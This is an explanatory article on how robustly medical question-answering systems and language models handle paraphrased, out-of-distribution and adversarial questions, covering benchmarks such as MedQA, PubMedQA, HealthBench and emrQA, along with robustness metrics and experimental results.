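# Robustness of medical question answering to reworded, unfamiliar and adversarial questions

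## What robustness means in medical question answering, and how it is measured

In medical question answering, a system answers a medical question in words or by choosing from a list of options. Most of these systems are now large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model can answer from what it learned in training or from documents that a developer supplies with the question. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

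Robustness means that answers stay correct when the questions change. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate these systems, says a robust system should handle paraphrased questions, questions unlike those it was trained on, and questions built to mislead it. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robustness from reliability, meaning the consistency of a model's output. For example, a model is unreliable if it gives a new answer each time someone repeats a question with the same wording.

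An exam score measures performance on one wording of each question, but users word their questions differently. According to *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (2026), small differences in wording, order, tone or urgency may shift a model's recommendation even when the clinical facts are the same.

### The test sets

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from a few public test sets that researchers alter. The most used is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* Its questions come from real and mock medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions from the US licensing exam, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. For each question, the compilers shuffled the original options and deleted one wrong option (a distractor)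 at random, leaving four.

Some MedQA questions ask for a single fact. Others open with a vignette, a short patient story, then ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test. In one vignette, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. It mentions his girlfriend, a trip to Cancún where he had unprotected sex, his insulin pump and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, and it ends with a urine sample that contains white blood cells but grows nothing in culture. The correct option is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the insulin pump and the arthritis are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

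The best system of 2020 searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages and got 36.7% of the English questions right. Wang and colleagues cite later scores of 67.6% for Google's Med-PaLM and 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. On the *MedQA* leaderboard run by the evaluation company Vals AI, the top scores on 16 April 2026 were 96.52% for OpenAI's o1, 96.38% for GPT 5.1 and 96.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A score near 96% on 2,000 questions, the size of the company's baseline sample, has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so these scores are too close to rank the three models reliably. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because nearly all of them score above 95%.

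Those scores may also be partly due to contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. MedQA has been public since 2020, and Vals AI warns that developers may have trained on it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), an assessment of 53 medical benchmarks, found that contamination risks were widespread and that few benchmarks tested robustness. A model that has memorised the text of a question can answer it wrongly when the text changes, so an altered test set may reveal memorisation that the original cannot.

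MedMCQA is larger, and its questions are much shorter. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 four-option questions from AIIMS PG and NEET PG, two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, and from mock exams for them. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 117 in the English part of MedQA, so there is less text to reword. The training set uses mock questions, the development set NEET PG questions and the test set AIIMS PG questions. The compilers removed development and test questions that were nearly identical to others. The best model they tried answered 47% correctly, while strong human candidates average about 90%.

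*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The mean score was 65.6% on MedMCQA and 78.4% on MedQA. These averages include models with fewer than 7 billion parameters as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they are a better guide to the benchmarks' relative difficulty than to what the best systems can do.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a system can answer a question by reading a research abstract. Each question is the title of an article, and the system reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. One title asks whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not, and the correct answer is yes. The set has 1,000 expert-labelled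 items, half of them for testing. Always answering "yes" would score 55.2%, the best model of 2019 scored 68.1%, and a single human reader scored 78.0%.

PubMedQA scores from different studies may not be comparable, because some researchers withhold the abstract and have the system find its own evidence. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) marks this version with an asterisk. On the ordinary version, which includes the abstract, more computation at answering time does not seem to help much. When Warner and colleagues let OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models reason for longer, scores rose on every benchmark in the suite except PubMedQA and one other.

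HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations for which the model under test has to write the next reply, rather than choose from answer options. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries made the benchmark, which includes a subset of 1,000 harder conversations. Physicians wrote a scoring rubric for each conversation. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* that some criteria cover what the reply must do, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and others cover what it must avoid, such as prescribing antibiotics. A second language model usually grades the replies.

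HealthBench leaves far more room for improvement than MedQA. Pan and colleagues tested several models on 192 selected HealthBench conversations, and the best, o3, a model from 2025, scored 42%. Warner and colleagues tested newer models and still found HealthBench among the hardest of their open-ended tasks. However, they replaced the original grader, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, and a change of grader alone can change the scores.

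### Three kinds of change

A paraphrase rewords a question without changing its meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. Deciding whether a rewording preserves the meaning takes medical judgement. The man in the MedQA vignette "denies gross hematuria", which means that he has seen no blood in his urine. "He has noticed no blood in his urine" is a fair paraphrase, but "There is no blood in his urine" is a stronger claim, since blood can be present in amounts too small to see. If a rewording program makes such mistakes, they can cause some of the model's apparent errors, so the better studies have clinicians check a sample of the paraphrases.

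Distribution shift is a difference between the questions a system was trained or tested on and the questions it is later given, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The later questions are usually new ones with their own correct answers, so researchers have no original versions to compare them with. They can only compare accuracy between sets of questions, which may also differ in difficulty. For example, the 13-point gap between MedQA and MedMCQA in the Medmarks averages could reflect unfamiliar material, harder questions, faulty answer keys or some mixture. Shift and paraphrase can also overlap. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mainly on formal medical text that struggles with lay language, which a researcher could test for by rewriting exam questions in plain words.

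An adversarial question is one that someone wrote or altered to make the system answer wrongly. Often the attacker only adds a distracting story or a false hint, so the correct answer should stay the same. Vals AI ran this type of test on models from around 2024. It used GPT-4o to generate racial stereotypes about patients, then inserted them into MedQA questions without changing the correct option. The two models that did significantly worse on the altered questions for all five racial groups in the test were Llama 3.1 70B and o1, which heads the leaderboard.

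Other adversarial changes do alter the correct answer. If the attacker turns "which drug should this patient take?" into "which drug should this patient avoid?", the question needs a new answer key. Researchers who mix the two types should report which key they used for each, because scoring the altered questions with the old key would mark correct answers as wrong.

### The measures

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, rewords them all, and asks again. The model gets 85 right in the original wording and 84 after rewording, but 7 answers change from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right.

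| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original | a = 78 | b = 7 | 85 |
| Wrong in the original | c = 6 | d = 9 | 15 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | N = 100 |

The four general measures are different ways of reading this table:

- Accuracy drop = 100 × [(a + b) − (a + c)] / N = 100 × (b − c) / N, in percentage points
- Flip rate = pairs in which the model's answer changes / N
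- Worst-case accuracy = questions right in every version / N, which for two versions is a / N
- Attack success rate = b / (a + b)

The accuracy drop is 1 point. This measure is the most common and the easiest to misread, because newly correct answers cancel out newly incorrect ones. Thirteen questions changed between right and wrong, but a reader who saw only the two totals would think the rewording had barely affected the model. The drop is also imprecise with a sample this small. Its standard error is about 3.6 points, so the true effect of the rewording could be a loss of several points or a small gain.

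The flip rate here is at least 13%. It could be as high as 22%, because the model may have switched from one wrong option to another on any of the 9 questions it got wrong twice, and the table does not show whether it did. Some authors count only changes between right and wrong, while others count every change of answer, so published flip rates may not be comparable. Flip rates are harder to measure for free-text answers, because someone must decide whether two differently worded replies give the same advice.

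Worst-case accuracy is 78%. This measure comes closest to what a cautious user would want to know, which is how often the answer is right however the question is phrased. It depends heavily on how many phrasings the researcher tries. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each version would be right on all ten versions of a question only 60% of the time. Real errors cluster on hard questions, so the actual fall is smaller, but a figure from ten versions is still not comparable with a figure from two.

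The attack success rate is 7/85, or 8.2%. It excludes questions the model got wrong at the start, so the 6 it gained don't count. Pan and colleagues call the same quantity the "jailbreak ratio". Programs that search for a damaging alteration may try several on each question, and the rate rises with the number of attempts. With one alteration per question, worst-case accuracy equals the original accuracy times one minus the attack success rate: 0.85 × (1 − 7/85) = 0.78. Readers can use this formula to convert between papers that report different measures. Studies that rearrange answer options have two further measures, ReAcc and ReCon.

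None of these formulas suits HealthBench directly, because a reply there earns a score on a scale and is not simply right or wrong. Its counterpart is the worst-of-k score. The model answers the same conversation k times, the grader scores each reply, and only the lowest score counts. With M conversations, and s(i, j) as the score of reply j to conversation i:

Worst-of-k = (1/M) × Σᵢ min[s(i, 1), …, s(i, k)]

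If four replies to one conversation score 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, their mean is 0.475 and the worst-of-4 score is 0.2. When k is 1, the worst-of-k score is the ordinary average. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance for the models of early 2025. This drop occurred without any rewording, so in Chang and colleagues' terms the worst-of-k score measures reliability, although people often cite it as evidence about robustness.

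### Asking the identical question twice

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A difference between the answers to two wordings can therefore reflect this randomness as well as the change in wording. To separate the two, a study needs a baseline in which the model answers the identical question twice.

In the example above, 13 questions changed between right and wrong. If plain repetition changes 10 out of 100, rewording accounts for roughly 3 of the 13, but if repetition changes none, rewording accounts for all of them. The accuracy drop would be about 1 point in both cases, so the repetition baseline is needed to tell them apart.

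The baseline is even more necessary in experiments that allow several attempts. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it has a 23% chance of failing at least once in five attempts, even if the "attacker" only repeats the question. The attack success rate from a five-attempt search should therefore be compared with the failure rate from five plain repetitions.

Warner and colleagues supply a worked case with models from 2025. They ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the options in the original order and twice with the options shuffled, and took the spread between the highest and lowest score. On M-ARC, a set of 100 questions designed to catch inflexible reasoning, the spread for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was 0.11, or 11 points. They then ran further tests with the order fixed:

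| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For Grok 4, most of the spread disappears when the order stays fixed, which is good evidence that option order affects its answers. For GPT-5.1, more than half of the spread remains, and the drop from 5 points to 3 is a difference of only two questions out of 100. The shuffled results alone would suggest that all three models are sensitive to option order, but for GPT-5.1 the evidence is weak. Like the accuracy drop, the spread is based on total scores, so it misses changes in individual answers that cancel out.

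Many published robustness studies have no baseline for how stable a model's responses are under repeated prompting. Chang and colleagues ask future authors to report this.

### Answers that stay the same when the facts have changed

A program that always chose option A would have a flip rate of zero. Stability is useful only when the correct answer stays the same, and a model can also fail by keeping its answer after the facts have changed.

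The PubMedQA item on statins can be turned into a simple test by swapping its two figures. If 33% of the patients on statins and 16% of the others develop atrial fibrillation, the abstract supports "no". A model that still answers "yes" is probably relying on what it had already learned about statins, or on having seen the item in training, rather than on the abstract. A researcher can measure this failure by collecting pairs of questions whose correct answers differ and calculating the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer to both. A low flip rate on paraphrases together with a high flip rate on these pairs would be good evidence that the model is using the content of the question.

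Responses are harder to score when facts are removed from a question. *Green Shielding* (2026) gives an example based on a MedQA vignette about a 66-year-old man with fatigue and an enlarged spleen. The original includes his blood counts and a smear showing immature cells with needle-shaped inclusions, which point to acute myeloid leukaemia. The altered version leaves out the vital signs and test results. Fatigue and a large spleen fit many diseases, and a doctor would order a blood count before naming one. A model that names the same leukaemia with the same confidence has gone beyond the evidence. But if the model must still choose from four options, leukaemia may remain the best guess, so an unchanged answer proves little. The test works better with free-text answers, where the model can say that it needs more information. HealthBench gives credit for that behaviour, and *Reasoning LLMs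 in the Medical Domain* lists seeking missing context among the things that models still did unreliably in 2025.

Paraphrase tests cannot detect this failure. Training a model to give the same answer each time could make the failure worse if the training data contain rewordings but no changes of fact.

### How closely the tests resemble medical practice

Chang and colleagues searched for studies that appeared between January 2023 and 23 September 2025 on the robustness of medical language models. Of 9,440 records, 33 studies met their criteria. None appeared in 2023, six in 2024 and 27 in the first nine months of 2025. More than half were preprints. The models these studies tested are now at least a year old. The review describes the studies' methods but does not pool their results, so it gives no overall failure rate.

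Misleading prompts, which introduce confusing, incomplete or contradictory information, appeared in 49% of the studies. Adversarial prompts, intended to exploit a weakness in the model, appeared in 39%. The clinical context was varied in 12% of studies, and parts of the prompt were removed in 6%. A study could fall into more than one category, and there was no separate category for plain paraphrase. The reviewers distinguish misleading from adversarial prompts by intent, so some of their "misleading" prompts are adversarial in the wider sense of questions altered to produce a wrong answer.

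Two physicians also judged whether each study imitated a situation that could plausibly occur in clinical work. Only 11 of the 33 studies (33%) clearly did, three were mixed, and 19 did not. Fifteen of those 19 were judged implausible because of what the reviewers call intentional misrepresentation, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong option is correct or hiding instructions in an image. Three more used inputs that no clinician would write, such as a vignette with the key medical terms masked out, and one swapped a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex. Nineteen studies reported involving experts, but only eight of those had a plausible design.

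The 33% depends on a fairly strict reading of "plausible". The reviewers classed a study that mixed small talk into licensing-exam questions as implausible, though patients do make small talk and some of it presumably ends up in what a model reads. A looser standard would raise the figure somewhat but would still exclude studies built around hidden instructions. Those studies test how a model behaves when someone is trying to break it, which matters for security but does not show how often ordinary patients or doctors would encounter errors.

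## Reworded questions about patient records: the emrQA experiments

Some of the first large experiments on reworded medical questions date from 2018 to 2020, before large language models came into general use. They used questions that doctors ask about a patient's record, such as "What is the current dose of Lasix?" The system received the question and the patient's notes, and had to copy the answer word for word from the notes.

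The systems were small neural networks that needed training on many example questions before they could do the task. DocReader dates from 2017. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns general patterns of language from a large body of text before it is trained for a particular task. ClinicalBERT is BERT with further training on hospital notes. Much larger models have since replaced all three systems, whose scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use some of the tests from this period.

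### Building questions from templates

Writing questions and answers about patient records takes medical training, and privacy rules restrict who may see the records, so a large expert-written dataset was impractical. Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) instead built *emrQA* from notes that experts had already annotated for i2b2, a series of research competitions on extracting information from clinical text.

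They began with about 6,700 questions from physicians and other medical experts. Software replaced the medical terms with placeholders, so that "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of |medication|?" Experts corrected the output, which left 680 templates. A physician then gave each template a logical form, a formal expression of the information that the question asks for. The logical form of the dosage question is:

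`MedicationEvent(|medication|) [dosage=x]`

The x marks what the answer must supply. The 680 templates share 94 logical forms, about seven templates per form, and Pampari and colleagues treat templates with the same form as paraphrases. Some of these paraphrases are only roughly equivalent. "What is her current dose of |medication|?" and "What was the dosage prescribed of |medication|?" share a logical form, but their correct answers differ if a doctor has changed the dose.

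Finally, a program filled in the templates from the annotations. Where annotators had marked nitroglycerin and a dose of 40 mg, the program produced the question "What is the dosage of nitroglycerin?" and used as the answer the line of the note that gives the dose. This method yielded 455,837 question-answer pairs on 2,425 notes.

### How a system could score well without understanding the question

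emrQA has at most 680 templates, so each has at least 670 question-answer pairs on average. If researchers split the pairs at random into training and test sets, almost every template in the test set also appears in the training set. A system can then learn what kind of text to copy for each template without ever having to recognise the same request in other words.

Pampari and colleagues measured this effect on a related task, converting questions into logical forms. A simple program that searched the training questions for an identical template got 31.6% right under a random split. When they instead divided the templates of each logical form between the training and test sets, the program got 0.3%, and a neural network fell from 42.7% to 22.4%. In *Advancing Seq2seq with Joint Paraphrase Learning*, Min, Raghavan and Szolovits (2020) made the same comparison with a more accurate network,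 which fell from 85.24% to 54.65%. The system reads only the question in this task, so unfamiliar notes cannot explain the 31-point drop.

Word matching offered a second shortcut. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, examined 50 question-answer pairs from each of emrQA's two main parts, one about medications and one about relations between problems, tests and treatments. The answer repeated the question's key phrase in 96% of the medication pairs and all of the relation pairs. To answer "Has this patient ever been on Flagyl?", a system needs only to find the word "Flagyl". The shortcut fails if the doctor uses the drug's generic name, metronidazole. Moon, He and Fan (2022), in *Effects of Information Masking in the Task-Specific Finetuning*, also suspected that BERT-type models rely on word matching.

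The questions were also so repetitive that most of them were unnecessary for training. When Yue and colleagues trained DocReader on 20% of the medication questions and 5% of the relation questions, it scored about as well as when they trained it on all of them.

### Expert questions on notes from another source

Yue and colleagues then took systems trained on emrQA's relation questions and tested them on 50 new questions from medical experts. The questions were about notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records. Twelve used emrQA templates with medical terms that had not appeared in training. Another 21 paraphrased emrQA questions, and the remaining 17 asked for something that no emrQA question covers, such as which chemotherapy drugs the patient is receiving.

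The researchers scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision, the share of words in the system's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the system's answer.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "an abdominal and pelvic CT scan with IV contrast" and the system copies out "pelvic CT scan". All three of its words are in the correct answer, so precision is 1. The correct answer has nine words, so recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. Researchers average F1 over all questions and usually report it out of 100. They often add the exact match rate, the share of answers that match the correct one word for word.

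| Questions | Number | DocReader F1 | ClinicalBERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA's own relation test set | many thousands | 94.85 | 93.06 |
| emrQA templates, new notes | 12 | 71.62 | 73.12 |
| Paraphrases, new notes | 21 | 57.28 | 62.04 |
| New questions, new notes | 17 | 35.35 | 48.79 |

Yue and colleagues summarise the losses as roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. These figures are percentage points, and they match DocReader's losses. ClinicalBERT's losses were mostly smaller, at 20, 31 and 44 points, perhaps because its earlier training had included MIMIC-III notes.

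Rewording explains only part of the 40-point drop on paraphrases. Scores also fell by 20 points or more on the template questions, which had familiar wording, so much of the drop came from the new notes and unfamiliar medical terms. Scores on paraphrases were 14 points lower than on template questions for DocReader and 11 points lower for ClinicalBERT. This difference is uncertain because the two groups contain different questions and are very small. DocReader gave an exact match on 7 of the 12 template questions and 8 of the 21 paraphrases, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that models with high emrQA scores did worse on new questions and notes, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how much rewording alone mattered.

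Yue and colleagues also ran a much larger test of word matching, replacing terms in 125,338 test questions with synonyms or abbreviations from UMLS, a database that links different names for the same medical concept. Giving DocReader an additional numerical representation of each concept raised its F1 on these questions by about 5%.

### Holding out some of the wordings

Rawat, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering*, designed a test that isolates wording better. Their paraphrase-level split works as follows:

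1. Divide the clinical notes into training, validation and test sets, so that no note appears in more than one. For emrQA the numbers were 433, 44 and 47.
2. For each logical form, assign 70% of the templates to training and keep the rest for validation and testing. Of the six templates that ask for a drug's dose, four go to training and two are held out.
3. Discard every question whose template belongs to the other group.
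4. Make a second training set that includes all the templates, and use the same test questions for both.

Two copies of a system, one trained on each training set, then answer the same questions about the same notes. The difference between their scores mostly reflects how much worse a system does when it has never seen the test wordings. The second training set is also about 48% larger, but this probably matters little because emrQA is so repetitive. A more serious weakness is that the validation and test sets share the held-out templates, so researchers who chose a model's settings by its validation scores may have favoured the wordings in the test.

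### Training with medical entities and logical forms

Rawat and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with two additions to ClinicalBERT. The first supplied information about medical terms. A program called MetaMap found the terms in the question and the note and assigned each a category, such as "diagnostic procedure" or "sign or symptom". The system learned an entity embedding, a list of numbers, for each of 19 categories. It then combined the embedding with ClinicalBERT's representation of the word:

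h = σ(W_t w + W_e e + b)

Here w represents the word and e its category. Training adjusts the weights W_t and W_e and the constant b, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Words without a category have no W_e e term. Even a wrong category could be useful. In one example, MetaMap labelled "infiltrative", a description of an abnormal chest X-ray, as a treatment. It made the same mistake in the question and the note, so the label helped to connect them.

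The second addition was another task. As well as finding the answer, the system had to predict which logical form the question had. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures the system's errors, and Rawat and colleagues combined the losses from the two tasks:

L = ωL_lf + (1 − ω)L_span

L_lf is the loss for predicting the logical form, L_span is the loss for locating the answer, and ω sets their relative weight. For emrQA, ω is 0.3, so the logical form gets 30% of the weight. All paraphrases of a question have the same logical form, so training on this task encourages similar representations of them. To find an answer, the system needs only the question and the note as input, not the logical form.

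Rawat and colleagues tested the system in a sentence setting, where it received only the sentence that contained the answer, and a paragraph setting, where it also received 15 to 20 surrounding sentences. They repeated both tests on MADE, a smaller collection of notes about medications and their side effects, which they had converted into questions using the emrQA method. The table gives F1 on the held-out wordings.

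| Test | BERT | ClinicalBERT | With entity categories | With categories and logical forms | ClinicalBERT trained on all templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA, sentence | 72.13 | 74.75 | 77.39 | 79.87 | 82.34 |
| emrQA, paragraph | 64.19 | 65.45 | 66.15 | 67.21 | 72.51 |
| MADE, sentence | 68.45 | 70.19 | 71.51 | 73.83 | 73.70 |
| MADE, paragraph | 63.39 | 64.97 | 65.71 | 64.58 | 66.89 |

In emrQA's sentence setting, training on all the templates raised ClinicalBERT's score by 7.6 points, and the two additions together recovered 5.1 of those points without the extra templates. In the paragraph setting, they recovered only 1.8 of 7.1 points. The paragraph setting is closer to real use, because a doctor who already had the right sentence would have little need for the system.

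On MADE, the additions recovered the whole loss in the sentence setting. But in the paragraph setting, predicting logical forms lowered the score, and the full system did slightly worse than plain ClinicalBERT. Rawat and colleagues suggest that MADE's eight logical forms had too little variety for the system to learn much from predicting them, but the same eight forms helped in the sentence setting.

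It is also unclear how much of the improvement reflects greater robustness to rewording. Only plain ClinicalBERT was trained on all the templates, so the experiments don't show whether the additions would have raised scores on familiar wordings by a similar amount.

Min and colleagues used paraphrases more directly, in the task of converting questions into logical forms. For each training question, their system picked a paraphrase and learned both to generate it and to give the two questions similar internal representations. This raised accuracy on unseen wordings from 54.65% to 63.75%. Starting the original network with word representations pretrained on the i2b2 notes was simpler and raised accuracy more, to 67.57%. Adding the paraphrase training to that version lowered the score slightly. Pretraining did not always help, as a version that used ClinicalBERT to read the question scored 52.48%.

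### Generating questions for new notes

The paraphrase-level split keeps the type of notes the same, so it does not address the large losses on MIMIC-III. In *CliniQG4QA*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce those losses without asking experts to write new training questions. They reasoned that notes differ more between hospitals than questions do, so a program trained on emrQA to write questions might also write usable ones about MIMIC-III notes.

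The method first uses a version of ClinicalBERT to mark passages in the new notes that could serve as answers. A second network predicts the opening words of several possible questions about each passage, such as "What treatment" or "How often", and a question generator completes each question. The method then trains a question-answering system, such as DocReader, on the resulting question-answer pairs.

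Predicting the opening words of questions is meant to add variety. For a note that lists acetaminophen for pain, one basic generator produced only "Does the patient have any pain?" With the prediction step, it also produced questions about why the patient had acetaminophen and how the pain was treated.

Three clinical experts prepared a test set of 1,287 question-answer pairs on 36 other MIMIC-III notes. They wrote 312 of the questions themselves and approved the other 975, which were produced by question generators. The table shows DocReader's results with the generator that gave the highest overall exact match rate.

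| DocReader's training questions | Exact match, expert-written (%) | Exact match, machine-written (%) | Exact match, all (%) | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA | 69.87 | 61.44 | 63.48 | 79.99 |
| Generated, basic method | 70.19 | 66.05 | 67.05 | 80.08 |
| Generated, with predicted opening words | 74.36 | 70.77 | 71.64 | 84.07 |

The gain over emrQA was about 8 points in exact match and 4 in F1. For ClinicalBERT, the best gain in exact match was only 3.5 points. Variety clearly mattered, but it didn't require predicting the opening words, since taking several different outputs from the same generator brought DocReader to about 70%.

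The 8-point figure probably overstates the benefit for real users. The generators that produced the training questions also produced most of the test questions, which Yue and colleagues acknowledge may bias the results. DocReader gained 9.3 points on machine-written questions but 4.5 on expert-written ones, or 14 more correct answers out of 312.

The test set also contains little new wording. In *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, a review of 47 studies, Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2023) found that 96 of the 100 machine-written questions they checked, and 54 of the 100 expert-written ones, followed emrQA templates. CliniQG4QA is therefore better evidence of how well models adapt to new notes than of how well they handle paraphrases.

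One of its examples also shows a weakness of F1. Asked why a patient had abdominal pain, the DocReader trained on emrQA answered "5. abd pain", which is the heading of an item in the note. The correct answer was the whole line, "5. abd pain: suspect secondary to chronic pancreatitis." The system's answer gives no cause, but it earns an F1 of 0.55 because all three of its words are among the eight in the correct answer.

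### Later use of these ideas

Researchers still hold out some wordings for testing. *ECG-QA* (2023), a dataset of questions about recordings of the heart's electrical activity, has 70 templates. ChatGPT wrote 20 candidate paraphrases of each, and the compilers removed or corrected those that changed the meaning. They used seven paraphrases of each template for training and validation and three for testing. Because the validation set contains none of the test wordings, this split avoids the weakness in Rawat and colleagues' split.

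*Give me Some Hard Questions* (2024) continues the work on question generation, using synthetic questions to train systems for clinical notes and radiology reports. It still includes the 1,287-pair test set, but notes that machines wrote most of the questions from the answers and that every question has an answer in the notes. Its other test set, RadQA, avoids both problems. Physicians based RadQA's questions on the stated reason for a scan, so they had less opportunity to borrow words from the answer. Bardhan and colleagues count 1,754 unanswerable questions among its 6,148.

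Logical forms remain useful when a patient's data are in database tables, because a system must turn the question into a formal query to retrieve the answer. Rewording still caused many errors in such systems in 2023. Bardhan and colleagues describe a test on reworded questions in which an older network retrieved the right answer 17.3% of the time. T5, a larger pretrained language model from Google, reached 52.8% with extra training data that included machine-made paraphrases.

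Large language models can answer questions about a supplied written note without training on emrQA's templates, and they have usually learned from their general training text that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. Developers therefore have less need for a separate system of entity categories or a second task of predicting logical forms, although some still train current models on paraphrases. In 2023 Bardhan and colleagues listed unseen paraphrases and unseen notes as open problems, but much of their evidence came from BERT and similar models.

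## Typing errors, synonyms and plain language

People who ask large language models medical questions misspell words, leave some out, call drugs by their brand names and describe problems in everyday terms. Most experiments on the effects of such wording appeared in 2026, although many tested models from 2024 or 2025. Researchers differed in how carefully they checked that their changes to a question preserved its meaning.

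### Misspelled and missing words

About 14% of health search queries contain typing errors, according to research cited by Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They tested an OpenAI GPT model, Meta's Llama and BlueBERT, a medical variant of BERT, on three tasks with 1,000 test items each. Only one task was medical question answering, in which GPT and Llama answered questions about a patient's notes. The other two were judging the sentiment of tweets and sorting research abstracts by type of disease. They report the GPT and Llama results by model family, not version, so it is hard to tell which generation the results describe.

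A program altered the text by scrambling letters to imitate typing errors, replacing words with others that sound alike ("decease" for "disease"), or deleting words. It applied each change at three strengths, up to 50% for typing errors and deletions and 30% for sound-alike words. Joshi and colleagues describe no human check of the altered text, and deletion often changes the meaning. For example, one of their questions asks how a drug affected the patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, and a reader cannot tell what the question is about if "icterus" is deleted.

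Joshi and colleagues report that performance improved or stayed stable in 151 of 270 cases (56%), where "stable" means a loss of less than 5%. But the 270 cases include every experiment three or four times, once for each scoring formula. A second count in the paper includes each of the 72 experiments only once:

| Change | Improved | Stable | Lost 5–50% | Lost more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
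| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

None of the severe losses occurred in question answering. That task's scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they do not show how many answers changed from right to wrong.

Some of the improvements may not be real. In the sorting task, an abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease". The model labelled it "neoplasm" (a tumour), which was also correct, and gave the expected label only when the program had damaged words such as "carcinoma".

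Lighter errors did less harm. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) added minor spelling and punctuation mistakes to questions about drug labels, clinical trials and treatment guidelines, and supplied the relevant document with each question. It tested GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. F1 stayed the same in eight of the 12 combinations of model and document type. Only Llama, the smallest model, lost more than one point, falling 6 points on trials and 5 on guidelines.

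### Paraphrases and everyday terms

Bhattarai and colleagues found larger changes when they paraphrased the questions. GPT-4o drafted the benchmark's 2,280 question-answer pairs, and experts, some with clinical training, reviewed them. The paraphrases came partly from people and partly from a model. The table gives the change in F1, in points out of 100, on a subset of the questions.

| Model | Drug labels | Clinical trials | Guidelines |
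|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| o1 | −8.5 | +5 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1 | +7 | +15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 | −8 | −7 |

These 12 changes average a gain of 0.6 points, but their average size, ignoring direction, is 4.8 points. The paraphrases therefore had no consistent effect, and much of the variation may come from the choice of wordings. The benchmark asks the same few questions about many documents, with a total of only 17 robustness questions for paraphrases, abbreviations and typing errors. One awkward phrase in an original question could account for most of Gemini's 15-point gain. F1 also penalises correct answers that are worded differently, so a paraphrase can change the score without changing the substance of the reply.

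Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, tested how everyday language and false health claims affect four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 nano). Layperson rewriting (LR) uses software to replace medical terms with entries from the Consumer Health Vocabulary, which links professional terms to common ones. Misinformation framing (MF) puts a false health claim before the question. The models answered 100 questions each from MedQA and PubMedQA and classified 100 tweets about vaccines.

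Lay wording lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, while false claims lowered it by 7.2. The tweets make the effect of lay wording look slightly smaller than it was on medical questions:

| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | Vaccine tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Mistral 7B | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The average loss was 2.3 points on MedQA and 1.5 on PubMedQA. Each set had 100 questions and the largest change was four fewer correct answers, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

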